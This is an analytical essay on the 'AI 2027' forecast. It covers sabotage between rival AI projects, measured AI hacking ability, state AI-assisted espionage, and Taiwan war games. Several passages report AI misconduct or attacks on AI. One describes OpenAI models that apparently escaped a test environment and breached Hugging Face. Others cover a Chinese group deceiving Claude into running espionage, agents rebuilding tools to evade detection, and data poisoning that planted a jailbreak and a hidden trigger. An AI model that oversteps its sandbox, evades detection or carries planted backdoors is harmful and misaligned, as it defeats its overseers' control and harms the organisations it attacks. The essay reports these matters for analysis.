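The forecast may also underrate China by leaving human insiders out of the sabotage estimate. Dean counts employees who leak secrets but does not consider what damage they could do. At OpenBrain, their number peaks at 20 in December 2026 and falls to none a year later. Someone with the right access could corrupt an experiment without AI help. The January participants gave a 51 percent chance that an American government project with 200 carefully chosen researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. They gave 32 percent for a Chinese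 project.

The forecast's author has since described sabotage as a somewhat under-explored part of the scenario. The team assumed the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, but was quite unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. The author thinks a world more favorable to attackers could change the story quite a bit by slowing both projects. The assumption that the efforts cancel out fits the forecast fairly well until August 2027, when neither side does much harm, but it fits less well in December, when the American effort is eight times as effective as the Chinese one.

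If both sides could instead cut each other's multiplier by 90 percent in December 2027, OpenBrain's would fall to about 105 and DeepCent's to about 33. The American project would still be about three times as fast, but each would be roughly where the forecast had put it two and a half months earlier. Sabotage on that scale would give governments more time to negotiate without changing who was ahead. The deterrence theory of mutual assured AI malfunction assumes a world close to this one.

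### AI hacking ability has kept up with the forecast

Dean's figures for December 2026 can now be compared with real systems. OpenAI's models scored 27 percent on a set of hacking contest problems in August 2025 and 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, then timed ten security professionals on a range of tasks. Two models from early 2026 could solve half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Lyptus estimated that the length of task models can solve at that rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

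The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a faster pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then beat the new trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer tell how far the model's ability extended. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

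Dean's forecast for December 2026 was a horizon of five hours for a team of five, or up to 25 hours of expert work. Lyptus and AISI timed individuals, so their results should be compared with the 25-hour figure. Extrapolating the Lyptus trend alone gives about ten hours by now. Mythos Preview was already reliable at 8 to 12 hours in the spring, and stronger models have appeared since. However, the test tasks are tidier than real attacks, so Dean would discount the results. The forecast looks roughly right and may have been too cautious.

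On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

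AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many of the best defensive practices and did not plant a way in. Both models took control of the protected research systems in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

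*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur attacker. RAND's grades use money and staff as a rough guide to an attacker's skill, which works badly once anyone with access to the right model can buy expert labor for about $170.

An AI company's training cluster would be a harder target than Zero Energy. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond. Zorz adds that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Most important for sabotage, the task ended when the model gained control. The test did not show whether a model could escape detection, keep its access or do harm in a live network, according to KBY Technologies'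 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A saboteur would need to do all three to slow a research program for months.

Dean's calculation of the slowdown depends on how far one side is ahead of the other, as well as on absolute ability. China's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is the best model with freely downloadable weights that AISI has tested, and it trails the leading American models by four to seven months at hacking. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, that lead gives the American side an advantage of about 1.8 to 2.8 times. Dean forecast an advantage of 2.5 times for this month.

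The poll suggested that serious sabotage needs a 10- to 50-fold advantage. At today's doubling rate, the United States would need a lead of 16 to 27 months to get one. OpenBrain gets its 50-fold advantage with a lead of about three months, but only because its hacking horizon grows 500-fold between August and December 2027. If AI research speeds up less than it does in that scenario, sabotage should slow a rival much less, even if today's models are as capable as Dean predicted.

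### States have used AI to spy and to copy

Espionage means stealing a rival's information, usually while leaving its systems working so the theft can continue. Sabotage means disabling or degrading those systems. Both can begin with the same kind of break-in, so a company that finds an intruder may not know which was intended. In the public record of AI-assisted hacking by states, espionage is much more common than sabotage.

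The first large case became public in November 2025. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity two months earlier and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers misled Claude, Anthropic's model, about the purpose of the work and used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The hackers sought data, and Anthropic did not describe any attempt to damage the targets.

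That way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that governments, criminal groups and individuals are using the same methods. In the state case it describes in most detail, hackers whose activity was consistent with Russian intelligence went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole correspondence and the designs of military drone components. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected their tools, and rebuilt any that had been caught. Suspected Chinese hackers had also reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The consultancy, which sells cyber defense to the American government, gives few details.

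Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Distillation is a cheaper way to benefit from American models than breaking in. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the accused.

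If Chinese companies can reproduce much of an American advance within a few months, China has a reason not to sabotage American laboratories, because the damage would leave its own companies with less to copy. *AI 2027* assumes two things that would each weaken this reason: that American companies stop releasing their best models, and that Chinese leaders come to believe the next model will decide the contest before anyone can copy it.

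### No public case of a sabotaged training run

There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged the training of a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think such attacks are unlikely at current levels of ability, because the United States and China are not yet in an urgent race for AGI and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. States have sabotaged nuclear programs, as in the Stuxnet attack on Iran, and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to soon become important enough to be a target too.

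Attacks on a model's integrity can take two forms. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, which is fairly easy to detect because the developer will see it do badly on standard tests. Model subversion leaves the model's ability intact but plants hidden behavior that serves the attacker, such as writing insecure code for particular customers. A state that could tamper with a rival's training might therefore prefer subversion. That would be a serious attack, but a forecast that measures only research speed would not capture it.

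The known cases of data poisoning, or planting material for a model to learn from, are closer to subversion. In 2025 a security researcher calling himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. Users could then bypass the safety rules of its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

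States have tried something similar for propaganda. The Pravda network, described in The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning*, publishes text meant to enter the training data of popular chatbots and change what they tell people about politics. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists the network as a state-level case. A model that has absorbed Russian talking points can still do AI research as well as before.

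These cases loosely resemble the "minor data poisoning efforts" that Dean expected from 2026. The absence of anything worse is little evidence for or against the forecast. Dean estimates that American sabotage would slow China by 2 percent this month. A Chinese company would lose about 14 hours of progress a month at that rate, and might not notice the loss, let alone announce it. Dean also assumed that attackers would begin covertly, because a lasting fault that looks accidental can disrupt a project for weeks or months. The first real test of the forecast comes in August 2027, when a 10 percent slowdown would mean DeepCent losing about three days a month.

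### Attackers, defenders and accidents

Dean expected the advantage to shift gradually to defenders, because AI that can find a flaw can also help repair it. In Dean's forecast, both companies would be nearing a point by 2028 where most attacks failed. Anthropic tried to speed up this shift in April 2026. Its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old. Anthropic then withheld the model from the public and gave software makers access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes the arrangement.

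It gives defenders a head start of uncertain length. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects models with abilities like Astra's to be freely downloadable during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Fixes also reach real systems slowly, while the Russian group's agents could alter their tools as soon as a security product detected them. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. For now, attackers seem to have the advantage against ordinary organisations. A frontier AI company could be an exception because it has more money, better models and a stronger motive to defend itself.

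But good defenses also slow research. After the Astra finding and a security incident in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

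OpenAI was guarding mainly against its own models, but a company that feared foreign hackers would need many of the same measures. A two-week pause is not much shorter than the three-week delay that Dean's 40 percent slowdown implies, and it would set a company back further as research accelerates. At OpenBrain's August 2027 multiplier of 25, it would lose almost a year of unaided human research. A state could therefore slow its rival merely by being a credible threat, an effect that Dean's slowdown figures don't include.

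The July incident shows that a cyberattack can also start without a government ordering it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. KQED reported that OpenAI said days later that its own models were responsible. Booz Allen Hamilton describes a model that had escaped from its test environment.

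If the victim had been a Chinese AI company in the middle of a race, officials in Beijing would have seen a skilled attack coming from an American laboratory and would have had little reason to believe an explanation that arrived several days later. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because individuals can now do work that once needed a skilled team. A government considering retaliation would have to work out whether the attacker was a rival state, a criminal or a runaway model, and it might have to decide before the model's developer knew what had happened.

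## A war over Taiwan in the AGI scenarios

A government that is losing an AI race and can't catch up by hacking could try to stop its rival from getting more chips. Taiwan is the obvious place to do it, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Scenario writers agree on this, but in some of their stories a war over the island decides the race, while in others ships and aircraft move about and nothing follows. Some critics think a war could come before either government cares much about AGI.

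### From signalling to invasion

In AI 2027, the conflict over Taiwan never goes beyond talk and military signalling. The Chinese hawks who want a blockade or invasion are worried about America's advantage in chips. But Kokotajlo and colleagues don't work out what a war would do to that advantage, so readers can't tell whether the hawks are right.

The same motive leads to war in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. Taiwan is central to the scenario called "Arms race". From late 2026, Chinese leaders in the scenario find an invasion or blockade more attractive, because American AI runs almost entirely on Taiwanese chips that export controls already stop China from buying. CFG doubts that China could capture the chip factories intact, so China would gain mainly by depriving the United States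 of them.

China tries other methods first. It steals models from the leading American company in 2027 and briefly catches up. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI campus and delays the project by a month. China retaliates against power grids near American data centers, but with little effect because the sites have backup generators. By July the Chinese president fears that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029. He proposes a pause in military AI and ties it to China's actions in the Taiwan Strait. Washington refuses because it cannot reliably check that China would comply.

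In one ending, Chinese troops land a month later. Thousands of American drones launch from hidden stores, and TSMC's factories blow up soon afterwards. As the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on several American data centers to disrupt the AI that American forces are using. The United States hits data centers in China and warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

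In the other ending, the Chinese navy surrounds Taiwan. The United States demands an end to the blockade within 72 hours, and the Chinese president threatens nuclear action unless the Americans halt their secret AI work. The United States then pauses some military AI programs and promises no further export restrictions on AI hardware. China makes a matching pause, cuts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals.

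China gains far more from the blockade than from the invasion, and TSMC survives the blockade. But China also makes a nuclear threat in that ending, and the threat probably accounts for most of what China gains. If Washington would give up part of its AI program to avoid a nuclear war, it is not clear why Beijing needed to surround Taiwan first.

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an online reply to AI 2027, has China invade Taiwan in late 2026. It keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions and changes the politics. A trade war has caused a depression, few Taiwanese chips reach the United States, and many American politicians no longer care much about the island. China invades because it can't keep up with OpenBrain using old and smuggled chips. TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory before the Chinese can take it. Both countries rush to build replacements, which will take more than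 four years. By the end of 2027 AI progress is very slow, and superhuman AI does not arrive this decade.

The story's author does not consider it the most likely future, and the economy has moved in the opposite direction. James (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, that TSMC's spending on plant and equipment could reach $64 billion this year after another record quarter.

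The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with research in the story suggesting that AI could become about 100 times more efficient before it reaches theoretical limits. If hardware would otherwise double every year, that gain would equal more than six years of new chips. The slowdown therefore depends on most of the gain coming slowly, and the story ends in December 2027, too early to show whether it does.

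### A war that starts for other reasons

These stories all connect the war to AI, but another online post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that China could attack for its own reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. Its author, who claims no expertise on China, points to the country's military build-up and Xi Jinping's likely wish to take Taiwan in his lifetime. When the post appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold gave an invasion a 22 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The author thought the first figure a little high and had bet against it.

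Those odds imply a 19 percent chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens before then. They probably exclude blockades. The post's author also complained that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention the possibility of such a conflict. The argument was stronger when those forecasters' median dates were in the 2030s, and the author concedes that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give it less weight. The forecasters' dates have since moved much closer, leaving less time for an unrelated war to come first. Still, even half the Manifold figure would be a large risk to leave out of a forecast for the late 2020s.

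*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines Taiwan as the third front of a larger war, alongside Ukraine and Iran. The United States has already moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf, and a long war with Iran could give China an opening. The post suggests that a Chinese victory, combined with economic warfare, might burst America's AI bubble and let China's industry take the lead by 2030. This could happen without the destruction of any factory, because investors pay for new data centers years before they earn the money back, and a financial panic could stop construction while existing chips kept running. But one commenter points out that the United States is a major buyer of Chinese goods, and that ending trade between the two countries could badly damage AI development in both.

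Estimates of how long a chip shortage would last differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines* cites one report in which other companies need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The shorter shortage would delay AGI by a year or two, while the longer one would make nearly every current AGI forecast wrong.

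A war that began over something else could still turn into a war over AI. Leaders might come to believe in AGI when their forces were already fighting and they had little to lose diplomatically. According to the post, they would probably then attack chip factories and data centers, and have little patience for safety research. In AI 2027, by contrast, both governments have months of peace to consider such attacks and decide against them.

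### What China would gain and lose

The argument for a Chinese attack starts from American dependence on TSMC. If the supply of chips stopped, the American lead in compute would grow more slowly. China could benefit without overtaking the United States, because a government that expects its rival to overpower it within a year gains from anything that extends that to three years, even if its own program is delayed just as long.

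American export controls strengthen this argument. They keep China behind in compute, but they also mean that China loses less if TSMC's factories are destroyed. Selling China more chips would give it more reason to keep the peace, but would also strengthen its AI program. The Council on Foreign Relations' calculation about Nvidia's H200 chips, described earlier, shows how large that gain could be.

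Yet China depends heavily on foreign chips despite export controls. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it to add compute equal to 1.5 million H100s in the year to mid-2026, with about 800,000 from Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled chips and 250,000 from legal imports. Foreign chips, mostly TSMC's, would therefore provide 47 percent of the new compute. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that the United States would end legal sales and crack down on smuggling once a war began, so China would probably lose most of this supply whoever controlled the island.

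Conquering Taiwan would not make up for the loss. Much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and according to the post, China probably could not win their cooperation or train replacements soon after a war. China's own factories might keep running unless the United States bombed them, which it would be more likely to do if someone had already bombed TSMC's.

The United States would also keep the chips it already has and could reallocate them. The American plan in AI 2027 to give OpenBrain other companies' data centers would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5 without any new chips. That equals 16 months of growth if its compute would otherwise double every year. A Chinese attack on Taiwan meant to slow the leading American project could easily persuade a reluctant president to do this, and the project would then speed up just after the attack.

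China would have to weigh all this against the harm from the war itself, including lost trade, military losses and the danger of a nuclear exchange. The chip motive alone looks too weak to make a cautious government start such a war. It could matter more to a government that already wanted Taiwan and was undecided about when to act. The Chinese leaders in CFG's "Arms race" are in that position. American intelligence finds evidence that they are preparing to invade in 2029, but they move in 2028 because they fear losing the AI race.

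### An illustration of a chip cut-off

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They start from AI 2027's shares for August 2027, with 70 units of compute in the United States and 10 in China. In a normal year, American compute doubles to 140 and China's grows to 15. In the cut-off, the United States loses 80 percent of its new chips and China loses none. New chips arrive evenly through each year, and each country's growth rate stays the same in the second year.

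| Time since the cut-off | US compute, normal | US compute, cut off | China's compute | US lead, normal | US lead, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75.8 | 71.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 3 months | 87.5 | 73.5 | 11.3 | 7.8 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 1 year | 140 | 84 | 15 | 9.3 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2 years | 280 | 112 | 22.5 | 12.4 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

A cut-off of Taiwan's chips would leave the United States with 16 percent less compute after three months, and 40 percent less after a year, than it would otherwise have had. The actual three-month loss would be smaller because finished chips already in warehouses would keep arriving for a while. A cut-off therefore does less to stop AGI the closer AGI is. If China had acted on the hawks' advice in August 2027, the United States would still have had more than six times China's compute in November.

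Chinese leaders would gain the most from cutting off Taiwan's chip supply a year or more before AGI, when they have the least reason to believe that AGI is coming. By the time the evidence convinces them, most of the chips that matter for building it are already running in American data centers.

Once AI does the research, compute can matter more than one would expect from these totals. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each at about 50 times human speed. They speed up progress only about 50-fold because the company lacks compute for experiments. Losing 16 percent of its chips would probably set it back by weeks rather than years. The longer-term effects could be larger. Both endings of AI 2027 involve a huge build-up of robots and weapons during 2028, and a country short of chips would struggle to build them even if it already had superintelligence.

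The result also depends on how much of its own supply China loses. Suppose the United States loses a share *L* of its new chips over the year and China loses a share *K*. The American lead is then

(70 + 70 × (1 − *L*)) ÷ (10 + 5 × (1 − *K*)).

The table gives the lead after one year for several values. Without a war it would be 9.3 to 1.

| New chips the US loses | China loses none | China loses 47% | China loses all |
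|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 80% | 5.6 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 95% | 4.9 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

Losing its foreign chips would take away much of the benefit to China, but not all of it. Even if China got no new chips and the United States lost 80 percent of its supply, China would be slightly better off relative to the United States than after a year of peace, because the United States is growing faster and has more growth to lose. The attack backfires only in the top right corner, where the United States replaces half its supply and China replaces nothing. That could happen if American forces destroyed China's chip factories while plants in the United States kept working.

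China is not ahead in any of these cases. According to the reply to *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* mentioned earlier, a cut-off could leave the two countries about equal in compute. On these assumptions, reaching parity would take much longer than two years unless somebody also destroyed American data centers or China's own production grew much faster than 50 percent a year.

### Chips from Arizona, memory from South Korea

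The size of the American loss depends on how many advanced chips companies can make outside Taiwan, and in December 2026 they can't make nearly enough. TSMC's one working plant in Arizona has made chips in volume since late 2024 using N4, a process one generation behind the 3-nanometer process that TSMC runs in Taiwan. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the plant this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Those chips are for products such as phones, tablets and watches, so the total doesn't show how many AI chips the plant could make.

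TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona plant in 2025 and plans to start volume production of 3-nanometer chips there in the second half of 2027. It moved the date up from 2028 after American customers pressed it to hurry, the news service Focus Taiwan reported in January. The company planned to begin moving equipment into the second plant this quarter and into the third in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The third plant should reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4 but gave no production date.

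*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* assumes that replacement factories would take more than four years. TSMC's Arizona project supports that assumption. The company announced it in 2020 and didn't produce chips in volume until late 2024, even with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available throughout. A government in a hurry could waive permits and spend more, but it would have to do the work without Taiwan's help.

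Arizona should have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips once the company completes the plants it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. If that meant the United States kept 30 percent rather than 20 percent of its new AI chips in a war, it would end the illustrative year with 91 units instead of 84, and its lead would be 6.1 to 1 instead of 5.6 to 1. That difference is unlikely to change Chinese leaders' thinking.

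Washington could improve on that by ordering the Arizona plants to make AI chips instead of phone chips. If this preserved half of the normal supply, the lead would stay at 7 to 1. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, the president instead limits OpenBrain's use of chips so that enough remain for other essential purposes. A real president would also have to choose between AI and other uses, because hospitals, carmakers and the armed forces would be short of chips too.

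An AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan, and its first packaging plant in Arizona is still in early construction. If a war began this winter, factories in Arizona could keep making processors, but American companies would have trouble turning them into finished AI chips in large numbers.

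The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with the American company Micron as the third large supplier. A war confined to Taiwan would leave the Korean factories intact. But TSMC's 3-nanometer lines also make base dies, the control chips at the bottom of some memory stacks, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). Memory makers would have to redesign those products or find another manufacturer for the dies. If the war spread to South Korea or closed its ports, a chip plant in Arizona would be short of memory no matter how many processors it could make.

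TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, where it plans to open another 3-nanometer plant, in Tainan, in the first half of 2027, before its second Arizona plant starts volume production. American dependence on the island will therefore probably change little before 2028 and then decline over several years. If AGI takes until the 2030s, that decline gives a Chinese government that means to use the chip supply as a weapon some reason to act early. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole research staff during 2027, the second Arizona plant will barely have started production by then.

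## What war games say about a blockade or invasion of Taiwan

In CFG's "Arms race" scenario, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month after Washington refuses a pause in military AI. Military analysts have studied such attacks for years, mostly without considering AGI. Their war games show how soon each kind of attack would stop chip production, how it could draw in the United States, and how the fighting might spread.

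### The steps between peace and invasion

China already holds large military exercises around Taiwan. It could go further with a quarantine, in which its coast guard would stop and inspect merchant ships and Beijing would call this law enforcement. CSIS analysts, in a study reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), think a quarantine would demonstrate China's power without severely cutting trade, but would not force Taiwan into major concessions. In a blockade, the armed forces would take over and try to stop the traffic altogether. Missile and air strikes on the island would be a further escalation, and the last step would be a landing.

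The United States has never promised to defend Taiwan, so its response would depend heavily on how Washington interpreted an attack. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. China could say it was only enforcing its own laws, and Swift's examples include laws on making and exporting chips. A Chinese government in an AI race might therefore start by seizing AI chips while letting food and fuel through. An American president would then have to decide whether to use force against police ships over a commercial cargo. But chips are light and mostly leave Taiwan by air, so China would also have to control traffic through Taiwan's airports.

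Even a mild quarantine could do a lot of damage by frightening insurers. Meng Kit Tang writes in CIMSEC's *Asia-Pacific* section that tanker passages in the Persian Gulf fell from 138 to fewer than eight within days in 2026, after insurers withdrew war-risk cover. The Gulf was at war that year, so insurers might react less sharply to coast guard inspections. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, warns that even intermittent shipping delays could strain Taiwan's electric grid, but adds that China has yet to prove it could sustain a quarantine or blockade.

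The blockade timings below come from CSIS's games. The other entries are rough judgments.

| Step | When chip production would suffer | How the United States could be drawn in |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Normally not at all | A collision or a stray missile |
| Quarantine | Within weeks, if insurers withdraw and fuel runs short | Escorting merchant ships |
| Blockade | Gas runs out after about 10 days; manufacturing stops by week nine if no fuel arrives | Fighting convoys through |
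| Missile strikes | At once, if they hit the power grid or factories | Chinese strikes on American bases |
| Landing | At once | Attacking the invasion fleet |

### Invasion games

For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a CSIS war game of a Chinese landing on Taiwan 24 times. They varied the assumptions, using a base case, pessimistic and optimistic versions, and a version in which Taiwan fights alone. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the game was set in 2026 and each turn covered three and a half days. The rules based the outcome of each battle on past wars or on the calculated probability that each weapon would destroy its target.

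In most scenarios, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion. According to CSIS, the defenders lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy. Most games covered three to four weeks of fighting, which is long enough to tell whether a landing is failing but not how the war ends.

So a failed invasion could still cut off America's chips, if that was China's main aim. But it would be a terrible way to do so, because China also lost heavily in the games, and CSIS thinks defeat might destabilise Communist Party rule.

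That danger is also what pushed players toward nuclear weapons in a later version of the game. Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, ran it 15 times and found the greatest pressure when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the party. The Republic of Agora (2024) reprinted the list of outcomes:

- five ceasefires with a phased Chinese withdrawal
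- five ceasefires that left China holding part of the island
- one destruction of the Chinese forces on Taiwan
- one game with no settlement
- three strategic nuclear exchanges, with millions of casualties

Similar moves could lead to different endings. In two games China opened with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which damages electronics over a wide area, and the American team replied in kind in only one of them. The three nuclear exchanges don't mean that an invasion has a 20 percent chance of ending that way, since there were few games and the organisers designed them to study nuclear use. But the finding about pressure is worrying for the AGI scenarios, because Chinese leaders who thought that losing the AI race would end their rule might feel that pressure before the landing went wrong.

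The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, reached a slightly more hopeful conclusion from its tabletop exercise Azure Dragon. It found that a conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war, but that nuclear use in the region would not automatically become an all-out exchange. Heritage then tested this with AI simulations, but they are weak confirmation because the organisers based them on the exercise's own findings.

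### Blockade games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), the CSIS team's next study, describes 26 blockade games. They begin in 2028, when China declares an exclusion zone and orders every ship entering it to stop first at a Chinese port for inspection. Taiwan refuses to give in. The games run in weekly turns for up to 20 weeks, and the rules exclude nuclear weapons.

In the games, China has four levels of force. It can board ships with its coast guard, use submarines and mines, attack shipping openly, or strike Taiwan and American forces directly. The defenders also have four, from Taiwan protecting only its own waters to American attacks on the Chinese mainland. In 21 games the organisers fixed both sides' levels to see the result of each combination. In the other five, players could escalate or back down as they liked.

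In the war games, Taiwan could defeat a Chinese coast guard operation by itself. But once China used submarines and mines, they destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for the island, even though Taiwan's forces made a maximum effort and the United States delivered munitions. The United States then had to fight or accept Taiwan's surrender. In most scenarios where it fought, convoys kept Taiwan supplied. In one of these games, electricity production fell to 35 percent of normal before recovering, and the defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. China's losses were comparable.

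Two of the five free-play games became general wars, in which American missiles struck the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles struck Guam and Japan. The players were reluctant to escalate, but they responded to what they saw as escalation by escalating slightly further. In other games, they found a way to stop escalating. Five games are too few to estimate how often a conflict would become a general war, and the rules banned nuclear weapons, so the players did not face a danger that might have made real leaders more careful.

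A blockade would stop Taiwan's chip factories mainly by cutting off their electricity. If no fuel arrived, natural gas would run out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. According to CSIS, electricity production would be down to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, Taiwan could still be producing 80 percent of its normal electricity in the eighth week. Until the power failed, it could fly finished chips out unless China closed the airspace.

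If China wanted to slow an American AI project, it might therefore have to keep up the blockade for two months, risking general war throughout, to achieve what missiles could do in a day. A blockade makes more sense as a way to force concessions, which is how China uses it in CFG's second ending.

### The IISS workshop

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, studied what might make China attack Taiwan. For *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023) wrote three scenarios and asked a workshop of experts whether the behavior in them was plausible. Nobody played out the scenarios, so the study has no results on losses or outcomes.

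In the first, set in 2027, China's newest aircraft carrier explodes and sinks during a show of force off Taiwan. Nobody knows why, but the Chinese public blames Taiwan, and Xi Jinping orders a blockade. The experts thought he would want a quick political win and might back down if the United States responded firmly. An unexplained disaster at a Chinese data center could put the leadership under similar pressure.

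AI is part of the motive in the second scenario, set in 2032. China's AI research is going badly, partly because purges have removed leading researchers, and its generals fear that the United States will have a large lead in military AI by mid-century. The leadership decides it is "now or never", invades Taiwan and attacks American bases from South Korea to Hawaii.

The experts doubted that China would go straight to an invasion. They expected a cautious leadership to try a blockade first, then missile strikes, and to land troops only if both failed, perhaps with pauses in which the war could end. If they are right, the sudden landing in CFG's "Arms race" is less plausible than its blockade.

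The war games showed relatively little about whether losing a technology race would change Beijing's short-term decisions. Boyd and colleagues nevertheless concluded that China might act much sooner if it thought the United States was pulling ahead, and might wait if it expected to gain the lead itself. They added that either belief could easily be wrong, because information about a rival's research is incomplete and Chinese officials may feel pressure to report good news about China's.

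In the third scenario, China does have the lead. By 2037 it is confident of winning and expects little American resistance, so it bombards Taiwan until the government gives up, and only then lands troops. Catching up in AI would therefore not necessarily make China more peaceful.

### Where the year 2027 comes from

Many warnings about Taiwan name 2027, the year the race in AI 2027 reaches a crisis. The military date comes from the hundredth anniversary of China's armed forces, founded in 1927, and is unrelated to AI. Xi publicly set a "centennial military building goal" for that anniversary in October 2020, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026).

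American officials then made the date famous. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who led American forces in the region, told Congress that China could invade within six years (The Washington Times, 2023). In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi had told the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. Many people took this to mean that Xi planned to invade in 2027.

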